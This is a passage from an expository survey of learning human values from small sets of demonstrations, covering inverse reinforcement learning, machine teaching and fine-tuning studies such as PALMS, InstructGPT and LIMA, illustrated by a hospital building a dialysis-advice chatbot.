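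Reversing both the values and the way of choosing in a sensible explanation gives another that fits the physician's replies equally well and is about as short. In the reversed version, she wants the worst for her patients but reliably chooses whatever defeats that aim. Nobody would believe this, but neither her replies nor a preference for simplicity rules it out.

The argument requires a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short, which is a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, though they support this with evidence about human bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture. They also consider other measures of simplicity, including one that counts running time, and find that these don't remove the problem.

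Knowing how someone reached a decision can help an observer infer what they value. In one poker example, Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in, which fits two opposite aims. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. An observer could tell these aims apart from the steps of her reasoning if they knew what each step referred to.

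### How far assumptions help

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

A common assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value to that person. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones, and how often an expert chooses an option indicates how strongly she prefers it. A physician who encourages nine in ten similar patients to continue values that option above the alternative by log 9, or about 2.2 units. If she encourages six in ten, the difference is about 0.4. Zero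 reward everywhere no longer fits her choices, because it predicts an even split.

Assuming a single noisy expert can lead to badly wrong inferences when the data come from several people. Suppose six of ten replies encourage patients to continue and were written by physicians who firmly believe in doing so, while the other four come from a colleague who is just as firmly opposed. A program that makes this assumption would infer one physician who is nearly indifferent, although all of them hold firm views.

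The over-optimistic physician makes the same mistake every time, and a program that models all mistakes as random will interpret this bias as a strong preference. Researchers have therefore built more realistic models of human choice that account for people's dislike of risk or the extra weight they give to the near future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

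No model of human choice will be completely right, so Skalse and Abate study how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, the problem may be manageable, but if they can cause large ones, the method may be unusable for finding out what people want. They study three standard models of the expert, in which she is perfectly optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward while keeping her choices as varied as possible. For each, they work out exactly which reward functions cannot be distinguished using her behaviour, and which departures from the model still allow sound inference.

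A learner can also be wrong about the expert's circumstances. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues studied learners that were mistaken about which options a person had, and found that the results were sometimes catastrophic. If the physicians never suggest dialysis at home, they may disapprove of it, or their hospital may not offer it. In that case, a program that assumes they could have suggested it would wrongly infer that they disapprove.

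Skalse and Abate review earlier work showing that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity about an expert's values, at least for experts who fit the assumed model. In the dialysis example, the patient considering the risky operation would let a learner distinguish the physician who scores stopping at 0.9 from the one who scores it at 0.1. An expert who knows what a learner is trying to find out can also choose especially informative examples.

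A developer does not have to pick a single reward. *Offline Inverse RL* describes a 2021 reformulation by Metelli and colleagues that computes the set of all rewards compatible with the demonstrations. A hospital could let its chatbot advise patients only where all the rewards in the set agree, and refer them to a physician otherwise. The set would still depend on an assumption about how the physicians make mistakes.

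The physicians' written replies also give the hospital evidence that a bare record of choices lacks. If a reply mentions an 80% chance of easier sessions and the hospital's records show 30%, the hospital can see the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since writing "80%" is behaviour too, and some strange planner could explain it. But the modest assumption that physicians usually mean what they write about the odds is enough to reject that planner. The hospital therefore has reason to ask physicians for their estimates and reasoning along with their advice.

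### Experts who settle for good enough

An expert may choose an option that isn't the best without making a mistake. In 1956, Herbert Simon proposed that people facing hard decisions often look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A physician near the end of a shift may send a short reply because it is good enough. A program that assumes she writes the best reply she can would conclude that she values brevity.

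Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, built a training method on Simon's idea. It tries to produce behaviour that the demonstrator would accept, without working out what the demonstrator's standards are. Developers first choose several costs, such as how far a simulated spacecraft lands from its target and how fast it rotates. The method then compares an attempt by the learner, ξ, with a demonstration, ξ̃, and trains the learner to reduce

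Σ_k max(0, α_k[f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)] + 1)

where f_k is the k-th cost and α_k sets the margin by which the learner has to beat the demonstration. With both α's set to 1, suppose the demonstrator lands 3 units off target with a rotation of 2, and the learner lands 1 unit off with a rotation of 1.5. The first cost adds nothing to the sum, since 1 − 3 + 1 is negative. The second adds 0.5, because the learner is better but not by the full margin.

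If the sum reaches zero, the learner has done better on every cost. The demonstrator should then accept the result however she weighs the costs against one another, as long as she wants all of them low, so the method does not need to find her weights. Under some technical conditions, it also guarantees a level of performance on new cases. For example, if the learner has not beaten 20 out of 80 demonstrations by the margin on at least one cost, its behaviour will on average be acceptable in at least 75% of new cases of the same kind.

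In five simulated control tasks, the main version of the new method produced acceptable behaviour more often than a randomly chosen demonstration did. Behavioural cloning did so in only one task, but in that task it did much better than the new method. Shah and colleagues also trained on landings by non-experts using a game controller. The non-experts scored 173 on average, the main version scored 193 and cloning scored −75. Four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6, so its success with human data depended heavily on which version was used.

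The approach suits skills better than conflicts of value. A landing can be both more accurate and smoother, but the woman on dialysis may have no option that gives her a longer life and also respects her wish to stop. If a physician's reply already serves one of these aims as well as it can without giving up more of the other, no other reply can do better on both. The chatbot's designer then still has to know or choose how much weight to give each.

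### Ranking values that already have names

Some researchers start from a list of values that people recognise, so that the learned reward has a readable meaning. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, separate two things a program has to learn. The grounding of a value is what counts as serving it in a particular setting. A value system is the importance that a particular person, or a program acting for that person, gives to each value. They represent each value by its own reward and combine the rewards with personal weights:

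R_j(s, a) = w_{j1}R_1(s, a) + … + w_{jm}R_m(s, a)

Here R_i measures how well action a serves value i in state s, and w_{ji} is the weight person j gives that value. The program learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of action sequences.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues based one of their two tests on route choice in a simulated road network inspired by Shanghai's. The travellers are software agents, so the test does not measure the values of real drivers. If a traveller cared about both speed and safety, choosing a slow but safe route would suggest that safety mattered more. But if the fastest roads were usually also the safest, most journeys would reveal little about which mattered more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that such correlations between values made the travellers' value systems harder to learn.

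For the hospital, this approach has the advantage of keeping the three physicians' values separate. A program could give each physician their own set of weights, and anyone could see that the palliative care doctor gave more weight to patients' wishes. Medicine also already has a list of values to use. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention earlier research that used studies of users to learn how actions relate to four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just.

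The method makes strong assumptions, however. Someone has to choose the list of values, and a program cannot give weight to one that is missing. The method also assumes that behaviour mainly reflects values, so an over-optimistic physician would again seem to care more about a longer life than she does. And in a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Many physicians would not accept this for some principles, such as never treating a competent adult who refuses.

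### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Researchers distinguish two kinds of value learning. Narrow value learning means producing the behaviour people want in one domain, without expecting it to extend to very different circumstances. Ambitious value learning means finding the criteria by which people judge outcomes good or bad, accurately enough to apply them in situations nobody has faced. It is harder partly because people may not yet have any criteria for such situations. The two differ in degree, since a domain can be as small as one kind of patient message or as wide as medicine.

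Behavioural cloning is a form of narrow value learning, and so is most inverse reinforcement learning in practice. Inferring a reward can still have advantages within a domain. Suppose an expert uses two methods equally often to solve a problem, and a program can reproduce only the first. A clone will try both equally often and do the second badly, whereas a program that has inferred a reward can stick to the first. But that program will also drop the second method if it is a palliative care doctor's way of talking to patients.

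Imitation can support a claim to narrow value learning when the chatbot is used in situations that resemble the demonstrations. The hospital could test that claim by having physicians judge the chatbot's replies to new messages about stopping treatment. The 80 demonstration replies cannot by themselves support a claim to ambitious value learning, because they fit many combinations of values and errors that would lead to different advice in other situations. A language model might still extend them as the physicians would, since pretraining on human writing could give it some of the shared assumptions people use to interpret one another. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, including one that tests the same ambiguity in language models using preferences about cheese.

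## Experiments on which demonstrations to choose

The physicians' replies fit many combinations of values and errors, but a well-chosen set of cases leaves fewer combinations open. The simplest way to choose the 80 messages is to draw them at random from those the hospital has received. Suppose 1% of those messages come from patients whose wish to stop treatment is a symptom of untreated depression. The probability that a random set contains none of them is

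0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

If ten kinds of case each make up 1% of practice, a random set of 80 messages will miss four or five of the kinds on average. The hospital would need 299 random messages for a 95% chance of including any particular kind. OpenAI's PALMS experiment also used 80 answers, but its researchers chose the topics deliberately.

Choosing demonstrations deliberately gets the rare cases in, but it also makes them more common in the training set than they are in practice. This does little harm when the messages clearly differ, because the model learns which reply goes with which message, but it matters more when messages look alike. Suppose "I can't do this any more" is a sign of depression in 1 case out of 100, and the physicians know from the patient's file which case they are answering. If 8 of the 16 such messages in the training set come from depressed patients, the model will learn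 to treat half of all such messages as signs of depression. The hospital may want that much caution, but it should know that its choice of demonstrations is the cause.

The developers can correct the proportions by weighting each reply in the loss by its group's real share divided by that group's share in the set. Here the weights are 0.02 for the depression replies and 1.98 for the others. The eight rare replies together would then count for less than a tenth of one ordinary reply, so the correction removes most of what the selection added.

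### Showing and doing

People also behave differently when they know that someone will learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of teaching "even numbers" with three examples. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely to come up in a random draw, but a pupil who saw the first would probably think the lesson was about the number 2. Their model of a teacher is

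P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

where j is a demonstration, R is the reward function the teacher has in mind, and P_observing is how strongly an observer would believe in R after seeing j. The larger α is, the more the teacher favours the most convincing demonstration.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. The researchers paid half of them for reaching the goal and the other half for how well a partner, who would see their moves, could do the same task. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clear earlier than the others. Participants who were showing a partner the task took that route on an average of 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

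The second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which took away points. People who were showing walked over more kinds of safe tile and sometimes walked in loops on them, as if to stress that they were safe. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others. Both groups earned about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program then inferred the tile values more accurately from the paths of people who were showing, although it was not designed to learn from deliberate teaching.

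A clone trained on the same paths would instead learn to copy the loops. The physicians face a similar choice when they write for the hospital. A physician who knows that her reply is a training example may spell out considerations that she would leave unsaid with a tired patient. The extra text helps a program infer her values, but supervised fine-tuning will teach the chatbot to write at that length to everyone. Looping on safe tiles carried no penalty for the participants, but a frightened patient may find a long reply hard to take in.

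### Picking the cases by algorithm

Machine teaching is the study of how to find the smallest set of examples that will teach a learner a given target. When the learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, each demonstrated choice rules out the reward functions under which a different choice would have been better, and a good demonstration rules out many of them.

In the example of the patient whose dialysis sessions only an operation could ease, choosing the cases can greatly reduce how many a learner needs. With success again scored 1 and failure 0, let v be a physician's score for stopping dialysis. She will encourage the operation when its chance of success is greater than v. Suppose v is 0.6. If the hospital showed a learner her advice in 80 random cases, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the learner could on average narrow v to a range about 0.025 wide. Her advice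 in two chosen cases, with chances of 59% and 61%, would narrow v to a range 0.02 wide. A case with a 95% chance of success is nearly useless, since almost any physician would encourage that operation.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It draws many random sets of reward weights, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that rules out the most remaining sets. On maps where an agent had to find its way to a target, the chosen demonstrations tended to start at points where two routes were almost equally good. Learners that got demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

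They also asked 80 people to pick demonstrations for the same tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square and the software drew the best path from it, so the experiment tested only how well they chose cases. Of the 40 people without guidance, 5 chose an optimal set. The other 40 read a short explanation that a path is more informative when the nearby alternatives are also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set, an improvement but still fewer than half. The guided group left less uncertainty about the reward in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. In that task, 54% of the candidate rewards remained possible after unguided teachers' demonstrations, 30% after guided teachers', and 0.06% after the program's single demonstration.

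Cakmak and Lopes's program has a flaw that Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified. If it demonstrates two equally good actions in the same situation, the set of rewards that fit becomes infinitely thin. The program measures its volume as zero and stops, even though many different rewards still fit. Brown and Niekum's replacement, SCOT, doesn't measure volume. It works in five steps:

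1. From the teacher's reward function, compute the best policy and what each possible action would lead to.
2. Write down every condition that the reward weights must meet for that policy to be the best one.
3. Delete the conditions that follow from others.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from every starting point, and note which conditions each one would reveal.
5. Pick the candidate that reveals the most conditions not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

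Brown and Niekum compared the two programs on 20 random grids with eight features.

| Method | Choices shown | Learner's wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |

The older program's sets were smaller because it stopped too early.

Both programs need the teacher's reward function as an input. Someone who picks the 59% and 61% cases must already know that v is 0.6, but the hospital is collecting demonstrations because its physicians cannot state such numbers. Machine teaching is therefore more useful to the hospital as a description of a good set of demonstrations than as a way to build one.

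The hospital could instead find v by asking the physician about one case at a time. It would start with a case that has a 50% chance of success, move up to 75% if she would help the patient stop, and keep halving the range. If she answers consistently, six answers would narrow v to a range about 0.016 wide. Brown and Niekum tested several ways for a learner to choose its own questions like this, using SCOT's demonstrations as the benchmark. The best method, which asked about situations where a mistake might be most serious, came close to the benchmark. Another, which asked about situations where the learner was least sure what to do, ended up no better than random questions.

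### Learners that expect a teacher

A learner can draw stronger conclusions if it assumes the demonstrations were chosen to teach it. Brown and Niekum built one that searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations are both correct and informative. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than a standard program. But SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so they were as informative as the learner assumed.

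Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined what happens when a learner is wrong about whether a person is teaching. A literal person does the task, while a pedagogic person picks actions that will inform a literal learner. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes the person is pedagogic. In their example, a person walks on the pavement next to a lawn. If she is teaching, the learner can conclude that walking on the grass is forbidden, but if she is only going somewhere, she may have taken the pavement by chance.

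The same thing can happen with a physician's silence. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 1/2 that she accepts stopping dialysis as a reasonable choice. If she accepts it, her ordinary replies mention it half the time, and her teaching replies always do. If she doesn't, she never mentions it. After one reply that omits it, a literal learner gives a probability of 2/3 that she rejects the option, while a pedagogic learner gives a probability of 1. The table shows each learner's average squared error, which is zero when the learner assigns probability 1 to the truth.

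| | Physician writes ordinary replies | Physician is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Pedagogic learner | 0.25 | 0 |

The pedagogic learner has both the best result and the worst. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any task where the person and the learner share the same goal. Write U(person, learner) for how well a pair does, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

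U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal learner is the best response to a literal person. A developer who doesn't know which kind of person wrote the data therefore risks less with a literal learner.

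Milli and Dragan then used the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were showing it. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were showing the task, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason seems to be that people who mean to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of the people asked to show the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

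A more accurate model of the teachers did not fix the pedagogic learner. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example in which the model that better predicts what people do is worse for inferring what they want. The literal assumption is also safer for the hospital, especially because its physicians will probably write some replies with the chatbot in mind and others as if to a patient. Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that a pause or a repetition in a communicative demonstration carries special meaning only because the actor and the observer both understand that the actor wants to convey something. There is no such convention between a physician and a training program unless the developers build one in and the physician knows what it is.

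### Spending 20 demonstrations

A team can also use the system's failures to decide what to ask the expert for next. DAgger does this by having the expert label situations that the system gets into, but it doesn't select the failures most worth the expert's time. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) studied that choice in *DISEIL*, with a limit of 20 demonstrations.

The method runs the current policy many times and marks the point in each failed run where the policy first becomes unreliable. It groups these points by the positions of the robot and the object, so that each group contains failures with the same probable cause. It then picks one of the largest groups, favouring severe failures and avoiding kinds it has recently corrected. Two language models, one of which can read images, write a request for a demonstration, and a separate program checks that the robot can physically carry it out. The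 expert gives the demonstration, the method retrains the policy from scratch, and the cycle repeats.

Khanal and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, such as wiping a table and opening a door, each with two kinds of input, for ten settings in total. Within each setting, every method had the same starting demonstrations, expert, budget and training schedule. DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, though it tied for first in one. It led the next best method by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a range of 0 to 5.6. The cleanest comparison is with Diff-DAgger, which detects failures by the same rule but corrects whichever failure triggered it. DISEIL led Diff-DAgger by an average of about 2.6 points in the eight settings where both ran. Several of the individual leads are small enough to be chance, so the evidence is mainly that the leads are consistent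 across settings.

The choice of demonstrations mattered most when there were few of them. In the three settings where Khanal and colleagues varied the budget, the lead averaged 9.1 points with 10 demonstrations, 2.9 with 20 and 2.8 with 40. When they dropped the grouping and always corrected the single worst failure, success fell by 4.4 points, more than when they removed any other part. They ran that test only once in each of three settings and call the result a first indication.

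The hospital could copy the procedure by running the chatbot on test messages, sorting the bad replies into groups, such as missed signs of depression or pressure on patients who have already decided, and asking the physicians for replies across the groups. But all of Khanal and colleagues' tasks were simulated, and a person gave the demonstrations only in the simplest one. The grouping relied on exact positions from the simulator. They also measured the budget in demonstrations rather than the expert's time, and a demonstration that starts earlier in a task may take longer to give.

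### Scarce feedback on work that is hard to grade

The quality of a reply to a patient is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a robot has opened a door. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two tasks that also depend on judgement, writing short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment research. In their method, an expert comments on the model's own work instead of writing examples of good work. Because an expert cannot read everything a model produces in training, a weaker model does the routine grading and learns from the expert's comments.

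The developers train the model until further training would raise the grader's scores but lower the expert's opinion of the model's work. They then collect new written feedback from the expert on the model's latest work, update the grader and resume training. In the version that uses fine-tuning, they update the grader at fixed intervals.

Ye and Benton measured the gap between the untrained model and one trained directly on the expert's scores. The direct training used on the order of 100,000 scores. The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered and how much less feedback it used.

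| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader that learned nothing from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the grader's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times less | up to 35%, with 30 times less |
| Grader fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times less, 100% with 3 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

For the research plans, a grader given feedback in its prompt did no better than one that had never seen any. Fine-tuning worked in both tasks because of the written comments. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update, while one that learned only from the comments did as well as one that had both. If the hospital's physicians have time to review the chatbot's replies, this is a reason to prioritize asking for written comments over scores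 out of ten.

Ye and Benton also tested whether it matters which pieces of work the expert comments on. They compared random selection with two rules, which picked either the work on which the grader's repeated scores varied most or the work on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither rule brought the grader closer to the expert. This seems to conflict with the DISEIL results, but the tests differ. Ye and Benton chose examples one at a time by a score, which is close to the "worst failure first" rule that did badly in Khanal and colleagues' test. They also tested selection only with feedback placed in a prompt, and that feedback had little effect anyway. Their result still suggests that choosing the hardest cases is not enough to make a small set good.

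In both tasks, a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human expert. It could comment thousands of times without tiring, and it was a single judge. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even the reduced amount of feedback would be a lot for people to give. For stories, the fine-tuning version that used the least feedback started with 3,000 comments and added 1,500 at each update. If each comment took ten minutes, three physicians splitting the first 3,000 would each need about 167 hours.

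### From grid worlds to the clinic

The coverage arithmetic applies to any random sample, including one of medical cases. Close calls should also be valuable in medicine, because a decision that every physician would make shows little about how any of them weighs a longer life against a patient's wishes. The hospital can find close calls without an algorithm by asking its physicians which recent cases were hardest to decide.

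But close calls are also where experts disagree. Suppose the three physicians score stopping dialysis at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. All three would encourage an operation with a 95% chance of success and advise against one with a 5% chance. At 59%, one would encourage it and two would not. In a grid world, the informative cases reveal a single reward function, but here they reveal three. If the hospital sends each message to only one physician to save time, the advice in the closest cases will depend on which physician receives them. The hospital could avoid this by having all three answer the close calls and only one answer the rest.

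The guarantees for machine teaching also assume a learner that infers rewards. Such a learner can work out from two replies, one at 59% and one at 61%, that the threshold lies between them. The fine-tuning loss does not direct a model to that threshold. A pretrained model may still find it, but the grid experiments give no evidence either way.

Failures are also harder to define in the clinic. DISEIL's simulator reported every failed run, but at the hospital someone has to decide which replies are bad. If that person thinks doctors should press patients to continue treatment, replies that press too hard won't count as failures, and no physician will be asked to correct them.

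Demonstrations may also convey fine distinctions poorly. *Show or Tell?*, a study using a cooperative teaching game, found that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information. But teaching by language suffered more when the teacher and learner perceived different things. A physician's reply is both a demonstration and language, so it is unclear which result applies. Unlike someone demonstrating by walking across coloured tiles, she can add a sentence explaining why she asked the woman on dialysis what a good month would look like.

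## Experiments that train language models on small sets of chosen answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), two researchers at OpenAI, tried something close to the hospital's plan. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on 80 written answers. They then measured whether its replies on sensitive subjects had moved towards positions they had written down beforehand. Later researchers varied the number and kind of answers, and some tested directly how a model chooses when values conflict.

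### Eighty answers on sensitive topics

Solaiman and Dennison picked eight topics: violence and self-harm, health, human characteristics, injustice, politics, relationships, sexual activity and terrorism. They wrote a short position statement for each, based largely on US law and international human rights law, and presented these positions as one cultural view among many. On health, for example, they wanted the model not to diagnose anyone or recommend treatment, and on human characteristics, they wanted it to treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

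Solaiman and Dennison then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy; one asked why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. For the ten targeted questions, the writer worked from outlines that stated the position to take. For the rest, Solaiman and Dennison checked the answers against their positions and changed them where necessary. Under the style guide, answers were to have an encyclopedic tone, with no anecdotes, feelings or first person.

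The researchers therefore supplied the values in this data and the writer supplied the prose, whereas the hospital's physicians would supply both. The prose mattered too. When one of the researchers wrote the answers herself in a first attempt, the resulting model wrote less well and tended to give more biased answers. The training data did not include the outlines, though other researchers have since trained models on reasons as well as answers.

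Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model then answered 40 new questions three times each, with five questions per topic. Three hired raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position statement, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average ratings for the largest model.

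| Topic | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and self-harm | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The ratings rose more in larger models than in smaller ones. Solaiman and Dennison also scored the answers with software that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The largest model had the worst average score of all before this training and the best after it. The control models fell in between, so training on good prose alone helped somewhat.

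The gains were uneven, and the choice of questions may be one reason. Solaiman and Dennison published five of the ten targeted questions. Three of the five concern how people look or behave, the topic that improved most, and none concerns terrorism or sexual activity, which improved least.

Individual answers show what a one-point rise could mean. When asked how to treat cancer, the untrained model recommended a diet and cast doubt on oncologists, while the trained model advised seeing a doctor and listed surgery, chemotherapy and radiation as possible treatments. Another question came from a child whose teacher was abusing them. The untrained model defended the teacher. The trained model recognised the abuse and named people to tell, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice, advice that Solaiman and Dennison called actively harmful.

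The training did little harm to the largest model's abilities. On 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and language, it did slightly worse on 11, better on 6 and the same on one. The biggest drop was about two percentage points, on adding six-digit numbers.

Solaiman and Dennison also looked at which descriptive words the models most often attached to groups of people. After training, most of the slurs and insults disappeared, but new associations took their place. The most common word for Muslims in the largest model changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and one smaller model now linked Jewish people with "Intelligence". Some smaller models still associated Muslims with terrorism. The training answers were not intended to produce these associations, and the ratings on the 40 questions would not have revealed them.

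The experiment leaves some doubt about what the 80 answers taught. The control passages were plain prose, while the training examples were questions with answers, so part of the trained model's lead over the control may come from learning to answer a question properly. Solaiman and Dennison suggested a stricter control, a set of answers expressing opposite values. They also chose the number of examples by tracking the largest model's punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question, which mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. These mainly measure form, so a model might need more or fewer examples to learn a position on abuse.

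### Demonstrations and the stage after them

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of models named InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. The contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts, roughly 160 times as many as OpenAI had used in PALMS the year before. Most of the project's prompts came from OpenAI's customers and covered many kinds of task. In a sample of customer prompts, 46% were requests for a piece of text such as a story, and 8% were chat. The contractors were showing how a helpful assistant behaves in general, not in any particular profession.

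The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Fine-tuning alone achieved a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with two versions of GPT-3 that they had trained on large public collections of language tasks. Raters preferred those versions' answers only 27% and 30% of the time. The contractors' demonstrations evidently worked better because they answered the kind of request that customers make, while the public collections consisted largely of standard research tasks.

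The later stage improved the model further, and raters preferred the final InstructGPT to the model trained on demonstrations alone in 73% of comparisons. This doesn't show that rankings are a better use of people's time than demonstrations, because the final model was trained on both. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, but it was not significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

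The hospital's physicians are unlikely to have time to rank thousands of replies. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, propose a way to add reinforcement learning without any rankings. The developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations as usual and keep a copy of the original. The fine-tuned model then writes its own replies to a new set of prompts, and each reply y to a prompt x earns the reward

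r(x, y) = log [ p_SFT(y|x) / p_PT(y|x) ]

where p_SFT is the probability of the reply under the fine-tuned model and p_PT its probability under the original, pretrained one. A reply that fine-tuning made ten times more likely earns log 10, or about 2.3. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more common, while a penalty stops the model from changing too far. The new prompts need no expert answers, so a hospital could use thousands of real patient messages that no physician has had time to answer.

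Zhang and colleagues tested the method on skills. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged over tests of instruction following, maths, graduate-level science and conversation.

| Training | Average score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes through the data | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning, extended to about six passes | 24.2 | 29.0 |
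| Fine-tuning, then the self-rewarding stage | 32.4 | 46.9 |

In the third row, repeating the same demonstrations made the model much worse at maths, which is a risk for anyone with a small data set. The self-rewarding stage did not have this effect, but its benefits were uneven. In a second model, Llama 3 8B, it lowered the score on one version of the science test from 25.7 to 18.3. The method also started from 326,000 demonstrations, and none of the tests measured values.

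Values could cause trouble for this reward, because it measures how much fine-tuning changed a reply's probability. Suppose again that six in ten of the physicians' replies open by asking the woman on dialysis about her hopes, and four in ten by explaining what happens after dialysis stops. Fine-tuning has taught the model those proportions. If the penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

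p_SFT(y|x) · e^{r(x,y)/λ}

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 or 0.5. Take 0.5, and suppose the original model asked about hopes 20% of the time. Fine-tuning tripled that share and halved the other, so the two openings get weights of 0.6 × 9 and 0.4 × 0.25. The question about hopes then takes 98% of the replies. If the original model had instead asked about hopes 80% of the time, the weights would be 0.6 × 0.5625 and 0.4 × 4, and the minority's opening would take 83%. Training in practice would probably stop well short of these figures, but it would push in these directions. Plain cloning at least preserves the physicians' split, whereas this method can exaggerate or reverse it, depending on what the original model used to write.

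### Style and knowledge

Solaiman and Dennison suspected that their 80 answers worked by drawing on similar text in GPT-3's pretraining data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this idea into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training teaches it which style or format to use with people.

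"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a 65-billion-weight model from Meta fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples. Three-quarters were highly rated or carefully moderated posts from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a version of the same Meta model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

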